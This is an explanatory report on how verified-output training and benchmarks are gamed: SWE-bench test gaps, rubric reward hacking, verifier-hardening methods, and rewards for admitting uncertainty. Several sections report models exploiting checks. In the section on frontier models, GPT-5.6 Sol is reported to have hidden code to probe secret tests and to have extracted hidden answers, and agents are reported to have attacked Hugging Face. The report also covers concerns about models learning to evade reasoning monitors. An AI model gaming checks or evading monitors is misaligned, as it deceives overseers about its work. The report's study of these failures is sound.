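In programming, researchers can compare an automatic check with the judgment of the people who maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects, and a model succeeds if its fix passes a set of tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether fixes that pass would be accepted by the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code.

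Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 bugs. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good fixes. The AI-written fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and it didn't tell the maintainers who had written each fix.

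The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their verdicts were fairly noisy too. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

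Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem. A company could tolerate some untidiness, but when a fix passes its tests and leaves the bug in place, the tests have missed an error.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets to revise after comments, and METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the faults. The review also differed from normal practice in ways that biased the results in both directions. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally have asked for.

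METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing, which would be more worrying than a stable gap. Test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores by 9.6 points a year, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a large margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster.

All five models are now old, but a harder test from June 2026 suggests that newer ones also fall short of maintainers' standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Cognition, which sells a coding agent, recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to set the conditions for accepting a change. On the hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met those conditions about 13% of the time. Since Cognition picked these tasks for their difficulty, the figure is weak evidence of how models handle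 everyday bugs.

Models can be useful even when people reject much of what they first produce, because correcting a draft may take less time than writing one. METR found in the first half of 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seemed to be speeding developers up, but couldn't say by how much. It explained that many developers stayed out of the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small.

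Evidence from accepted work supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Models estimated these times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but people decided to merge every change.

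Research is harder to check than a bug fix. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be unusually strict about their own questions. Still, the agents got the experiments to run, which a computer can confirm, and the researchers objected to the finished research.

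### When the test is wrong

The tests on SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set, were broken.

OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how the tests originated. A programmer who fixes a bug in an open-source project writes tests to confirm that particular fix, and the benchmark then uses them to check other fixes. Suppose a programmer puts the furniture supplier's discount into a function called "apply_discount" and writes a test that calls it by that name. A model that writes the same rule correctly in a function called "net_price" will fail the test.

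METR found much less evidence of tests rejecting good fixes. Its maintainers reviewed rejected fixes for 27 bugs, and the tests had rejected a good fix for only one of those bugs. The findings are compatible, because METR asked whether particular failed fixes were good, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a good fix. OpenAI also looked only at problems that models had already struggled to solve.

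Test errors can cancel out in the average and still cause harm. Suppose 50 of 100 fixes are good, and the tests reject 10 of the good ones and accept 10 of the bad ones. The pass rate is the correct 50%, but 20 verdicts are wrong. A buyer who looks only at the pass rate won't notice. A developer who uses the same tests as rewards will give the model the wrong reward on one fix in five, even before the model learns to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

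### Scores on professional tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement. Its scores on tests of such work are well below its score in mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives three of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
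|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, and a designer can make any test harder. Still, a firm that bought Astra because of its mathematical ability would be surprised if the model failed two in five office tasks. The model is also improving at office work. Its predecessor scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 minutes for Astra.

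All three numbers come from the company that sells the model. Their usefulness as evidence about ordinary work also depends on how well each test's scoring matches what an employer would accept. METR's experience with SWE-bench is a reason for caution, and METR suspects that similar problems affect GDPval-AA, a widely cited test of professional tasks.

People can do the grading instead. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the Remote Labor Index, which takes real projects from freelancing platforms and has people compare the AI's work with the work of the person who did the job. It also mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A café's takings are hard to fake, but this is a single case, and a good location could matter more than good management. Having people grade many freelance jobs is slower and costs more than running a program, but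 it is closer to how a customer would judge the work.

### An experiment that would settle it

To settle whether success carries over, researchers need to train copies of the same model differently and then test them on work that none of the copies has practised. Comparing rival companies' models will never settle it, because the models differ in too many ways. METR's *Notes* describes a small study of roughly the form needed. METR trained four models to follow instructions about how they write their reasoning, then tested them on a different set of tasks. Their average score on these tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, so some of the training carried over, but not much.

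A laboratory could test whether success on checkable problems carries over to ordinary work by comparing three copies of one model. It would train the first only on mathematics and code, and give the second the same amount of training on a wide range of checked office work that excluded, for example, insurance and pharmacy. The third would get no further training. Insurers and pharmacists would then judge work from all three, mixed with work by people in their own field, without knowing the source of any of it. Each model would get one chance to respond to their comments. The training would exclude whole occupations because new tasks from a familiar occupation would test only whether the model had learned that occupation.

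If the first copy clearly beat the untrained one at insurance, training on mathematics and code would teach something general, and Sutskever would be wrong about the point he considers most fundamental. If only the second copy did, Patel's reply would be right, and developers could cover much of ordinary work without building a check for every part of it. If neither did, verified-output training could still become standard, but only one occupation at a time, where somebody had built a good check.

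## Whether a check still works once a model is trained against it

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on outputs from a model that hasn't yet trained against it. Training then makes wrongly accepted answers more common, so the earlier measurement no longer applies. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that when people compare a fixed set of answers, scoring errors only add noise, but during training a systematic error gives the model an incentive to produce answers that are scored too highly.

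### How a 5% error rate can become 99.9%

The objective for verified-output training rewards accepted outputs and penalises distance from a reference model, here the model before training. Its best possible solution has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(verify(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of output y before training, verify(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if not, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every accepted output, relative to every rejected one, by e^(1/β), whether the accepted output is right or wrong. If β is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.

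Suppose a model gets a hard question about pensions right 2% of the time. The verifier accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so before training it accepts 2% + 4.9% = 6.9% of answers. After ideal training, nearly every answer passes and 29% are right (2 out of 6.9), up from 2%. The verifier is the same, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 99.9% because the model now hardly ever writes a wrong answer that the verifier would catch.

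If the model had started at 60% accuracy on an easier question, the same verifier would have raised it to about 97%. A given verifier error rate therefore reduces accuracy most on questions the model rarely gets right.

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, which limits the damage. But the result can also be worse than the optimum, because a trick that works on one question often works on others. For example, a model might earn reward for a confident closing sentence on every question, but for the right pension figure on only one.

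### Lenient errors and random errors

Some verifier errors are much easier to exploit than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. They trained small models to explain decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can work out which features determined each decision and check whether an explanation cites exactly those.

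They then trained copies of a model against deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier checked that an explanation cited enough features to settle the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

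Random errors only slowed learning, since they gave the model no pattern to exploit. When the verifier checked only the final decision, as is common in RLVR, the model got full marks almost immediately and learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. Using a judging model to read the explanations did no harm in this setting.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure before training by measuring how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores tended to be too high. But the size of the damage varied between repeat experiments in ways they couldn't explain. Their prediction also relied on knowing the true score, which nobody has for a medical answer.

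### Scale AI's four training runs

For open-ended questions, researchers can use a panel of stronger models in place of the true score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. In each field, they trained one copy against GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap verifier, and another against GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. The four runs otherwise used the same training settings.

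Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers to 300 test questions in each field, using the same rubrics. The panel's grades never affected the training.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the model had just learned was real. Their exploitation rate is:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all rubric criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the panel unanimously rejects only the 3-point one, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

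The table gives each verifier's agreement with the panel's majority before training, followed by the exploitation rate during training.

| Field and verifier | Agreed with panel | Credited wrongly | Refused wrongly | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
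| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | stayed at 19–28% |

The paper labels the two middle columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all judgements, so each row adds up to about 100%. A false acceptance rate would be the share of unmet criteria that the verifier wrongly credited. The panel's models judged that the untrained model's medical answers satisfied about 29% of the rubric weight. If the same share of the criteria were met here, the false acceptance rate in medicine would be about 15% for the weak verifier and 7% for the strong one.

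Some of the exploitation rate reflects ordinary error, since a verifier with inconsistent verdicts will newly credit some criteria by chance. The rate rose by 26 points in medicine and 12 in science, which is stronger evidence that the model learned to exploit the weak verifier. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so the effect wasn't limited to the smallest model.

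Training against the weak verifier still improved the medical model. Its score on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The copy trained against the strong verifier reached 31.6% by step 450. A developer watching only the weak verifier's reward would have seen it keep rising and had no reason to stop training.

The two verifiers had scored much closer together when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure that weights passes and failures equally, where 100 is perfect, the weak verifier scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. That four-point difference did little to predict what happened in training. The strong verifier also matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may share some of the strong verifier's mistakes, as Mahmoud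 and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each configuration only once.

### What the verifiers wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. One medical criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (a lower concentration of red cells). The last column of the table below gives invented answers that would fail this criterion but might get credit.

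| The verifier's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| It treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "A low red cell count can be normal in pregnancy, because the blood's fluid part grows." |
| It accepts a loose match | 29.4% | "The mother's blood volume rises during pregnancy." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have produced more and more answers with the same kinds of gap, which suggests that a better verifier makes fewer of these mistakes but still makes every type.

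### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better verifier can't fix. When the panel's judges compared medical answers from the original model and the copy trained against the strong verifier, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% if they didn't.

After training, the judges without the rubric raised their average rating for completeness from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7. Their ratings fell for factual correctness (4.9 to 4.0), conciseness (5.7 to 2.8), and overall quality (4.9 to 3.9). The answers had almost tripled in length and contained more false claims.

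About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every possible falsehood or digression. The model could therefore raise its score by adding material. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric.

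The judges without a rubric were still told to count false claims and mark down padding, so long answers were bound to score lower. The result shows that the rubrics conflicted with a reasonable general standard, but doctors might weigh completeness differently. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and unwanted material and the overall rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.4.

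The model's HealthBench score rose by about ten points while that rating fell. The HealthBench improvement that Motwani and colleagues reported for their self-judging method could hide a similar decline.

A verifier can mistakenly credit an answer for something the answer doesn't contain, and a stronger verifier will do this less often. But if the specification is incomplete, a worse answer can get a higher reward even when every verdict is correct. The developer then has to change what the verifier checks.

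Programs can have incomplete specifications too. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 checking programs that Scale AI generated for office work done by computer-use agents. Every program gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers corrupted the most important number in the finished document, and none of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five documents kept a perfect score, and the other 13 lost between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many.

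Shi and colleagues recommend corrupting key values in this way before using any check. They also recommend combining partial credit with a hard gate that fails any document whose headline number is wrong.

### Stronger verifiers

Scale AI's runs give good evidence that a stronger verifier helps. It kept the exploitation rate from rising and reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But the whole panel still judged 15% to 28% of the newly credited criteria unmet, and the judges without a rubric still tended to prefer the original models.

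Cost is another obstacle because the verifier has to grade every attempt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge only for periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much as the training verifier.

A developer can instead use a program to check every criterion that a program can decide. In the method of Yu and colleagues, a language model finds the relevant value in an answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The method withholds the correct value from the language model, which might otherwise report an expected invoice total of £1,166.40 even though the letter gave another figure. An answer that fails an essential criterion also earns no reward for meeting the others. On questions about images, this method beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests, and audits found fewer false positives that a model could exploit.

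A low error rate on finished work is weaker evidence that a check will still work after a model is trained against it. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* describes a Microsoft system, unrelated to the verifier reported at OpenAI, with a false positive rate near zero, compared with more than 45% and 22% for two earlier verifiers. Those rates come from judging agents' recorded attempts. A developer who wanted to use the system as a reward would have to measure its false positive rate again after training a model against it.

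### Repairing the verifier after each exploit

When developers find an exploit, they can change the verifier to block it. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judging model into approving them. The researchers added a general check on style, and the hacking stopped in follow-up experiments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models can find and repair such flaws in advance, reducing stronger agents' success at gaming checks in three collections of tasks. That would let developers prepare a verifier for a model they haven't built yet.

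Other fixes have failed quickly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports using an agent to write both programming tasks and the programs that graded them. The agent often wrote graders that never ran the real tests. The developers added rules to detect known shortcuts, but agents got around them with custom commands. The developers then added a judging model that reads each grader and checks that it gives different results before and after the bug fix. The agent wasn't being trained against the rules, and a model trained against them might have got around them faster.

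*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no repair to a check can be final, because every check only approximates what people want. Tests cover too little, judging models become exploitable as the trained model improves, and expert review is too slow to use at scale. Developers therefore have to keep repairing checks throughout training, as Kirchner and colleagues did against their sneaky prover.

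The argument applies to proxies, but not to exact checks such as the greatest-common-divisor certificate. Checks for most office work fall somewhere between the two, and nobody seems to have studied how often they would need repair over a product's lifetime.

Repair also depends on noticing the exploit. This is harder with rubric rewards, because the exploits can look like ordinary bad writing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the usual tricks. It also studies how training comes to exploit known biases planted in a judging model, and an automatic detector is in development.

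### Dropping part of the rubric at random

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, makes the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a different random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All attempts at one question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a model learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary because a criterion rewards good organisation, the trick earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

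Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, both copies disappear only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that both copies disappear about half the time.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, graded their answers to separate questions every 20 steps. Without criteria dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it fell 16.4 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, dropout raised the score by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. It raised the peak score by about two points in science and hardly changed it in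 medicine, so the main benefit was a slower decline.

These gains are uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration only once. Their largest gain in medicine was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. When they repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1%, which erased the gain. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between those two dropout runs, but it also comes from a single run.

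In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and so did a rival method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which a model's attempts differ most. Dropout also has a drawback for tasks like the furniture invoice, because the correct total would sometimes get no reward. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should always count, but they haven't tested this.

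### Stopping early

Since quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. In Yang and colleagues' science run, this would have avoided a loss of more than 20 points. But the peak is hard to find without a stronger judge, because the training reward keeps rising even after quality starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compute how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, and they propose ending training when the gap stops shrinking. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

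The benefit was small in the medical runs against the weak verifier. Across three model sizes, using this signal to decide when to stop training gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best possible, while using the training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

Early stopping also can't detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong verifier, both the signal and the panel's rubric score kept improving until the end of training, but the judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the final one. A developer following the signal would have kept training and made the answers longer and less accurate.

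### Frontier models exploit checks too

Most of these experiments used small models, but a leading model can make a check just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

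| How METR scores an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could have done without cheating, and leaving those attempts out removes the results for several of the most informative long tasks.

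These results show that models haven't stopped exploiting checks as they've become more capable. They don't show that training against flawed checks caused the cheating, because they come from an evaluation, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect it. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it found that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

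A developer might respond by monitoring a model's reasoning and penalising any sign of cheating, but the monitor would then be another check that the model is trained against. METR credits OpenAI with not training against Sol's chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR is also somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It says it could become more concerned if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

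## Whether rewarding right answers teaches a model to admit what it does not know

A verifier that never makes a mistake can still teach a model to guess. Suppose a clerk asks when a supplier last raised its prices, and the model has narrowed the answer to four equally likely dates. If the reward is 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else, picking a date earns 0.25 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know."

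GRPO can reinforce guessing even if the model never reasons that a guess might score better. If seven of its eight attempts are "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess at the right date, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each admission gets −0.38. If every guess misses, all eight attempts get 0, so the training doesn't discourage guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive keeps models hallucinating, or producing plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

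Such errors begin in pretraining. Many birthdays appear only once in the training text, and nothing else in the text helps to predict them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer instead. Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala says in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such training could in principle cut hallucination to zero. However, a model could reach zero simply by declining every question.

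The harder problem is that developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains false statements. If two models differ only in that one guesses when unsure, that one scores higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

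### Charging for mistakes

They propose charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better. The last three columns of the table give the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

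| Threshold t | Charge for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The best threshold depends on the use. An office might accept a guess made with 60% confidence about which folder holds an old invoice, but want 90% confidence before paying one. If the question states the threshold, one model can serve both purposes. An evaluator can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

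Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests, but a developer could use the same scores as training rewards. That would work only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right reasonably well, and their argument can't establish that it can.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested whether ordinary RLVR makes models worse at declining to answer. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make contest mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition, which is like asking for the furniture invoice's total without giving the price of a desk. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the altered problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable, although they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

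Researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 ordinary contest problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this drop the "hallucination tax". The model already answered most of these questions before training, so RLVR worsened an existing weakness.

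Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining them reversed the loss. The table compares the two kinds of training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Declined | 8% | 85% |
| Altered contest problems | Declined | 2% | 90% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable factual questions | Declined | 9% | 99% |
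| GSM8K, school mathematics | Right | 90% | 85% |
| AMC 2023, contest mathematics | Right | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing from this mixture and needed one with about 30% unanswerable problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy on answerable mathematics problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

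The model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions seems to transfer beyond mathematics, since SelfAware includes questions such as where all the aliens are. But its score of 99% doesn't show that it can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones outside mathematics, because Song and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would score 100% on SelfAware.

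The reward gave 0 both for a wrong answer to an answerable problem and for declining to answer it. So although the model learned to notice a missing price, it still had an incentive to guess when a complete problem was too hard for it.

### Making "I don't know" worth more than a mistake

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) closed that gap with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scheme with t = 0.5, so answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. GRPO keeps that threshold because, within a group of attempts, "I don't know" scores above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones and below average when they are fewer.

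They trained two open models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and on three collections they hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. They ran each experiment once with retrieved documents that might contain the answer and once without. The table gives the averages for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct over the four collections, as percentages of all questions. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

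| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No | Three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Three-level reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised the share of right answers by less than five percentage points and the share of wrong answers by ten, because the model no longer declined any questions. This result supports the hallucination-tax finding, using factual questions that do have answers.

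With documents, the three-level reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice for an office unless a right answer helps nearly four times as much as a wrong one hurts. When the model answered, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% under the right-or-wrong reward.

The improvement held on the three unfamiliar collections and on GSM8K, where the trained model gave fewer wrong answers than the original (12.7% against 16.3%) and slightly more right ones. These results are better evidence of transfer than SelfAware provides, because the tests penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered. However, they all use short questions with known answers. Wei and colleagues also rank the methods by right answers minus wrong answers, which is what their training rewards,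 and someone who minds errors less would rank the methods differently.

### Rewarding an honest level of confidence

Even after this training, three in ten of the Llama model's answers were wrong, and nothing marked them out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this reward:

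R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The formula needs both parts because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence.

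The logarithmic penalty that statisticians often use also favours honest confidence, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their squared penalty doesn't have this flaw.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

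| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other collections: right | Other collections: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.37, equals the share of its answers that were wrong, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence was always near 100%. RLCR almost removed the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other collections, it cut the error by more than half compared with RLVR, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the error on unfamiliar collections was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with RLVR. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error outside the training domain is often high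 and that the model may be highly confident in answers that contradict each other.

A model can also be well calibrated without helping a clerk choose which answers to recheck. If it is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence after every answer, it has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this ability separately by drawing one right and one wrong answer at random and checking which had the higher confidence. With RLCR, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other collections, compared with 50% by chance. A clerk could use such scores to decide what to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to justify paying anything unchecked.

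A developer can also keep the ordinary reward and train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. On HotpotQA, this method gave a calibration error of 0.07, and on mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR (78% against 67%). The method requires running two large models, and it carried over less well to unfamiliar questions. Still, its results suggest that much of the benefit comes from scoring confidence against the truth, whether or not that score is part of the answering model's own reward.

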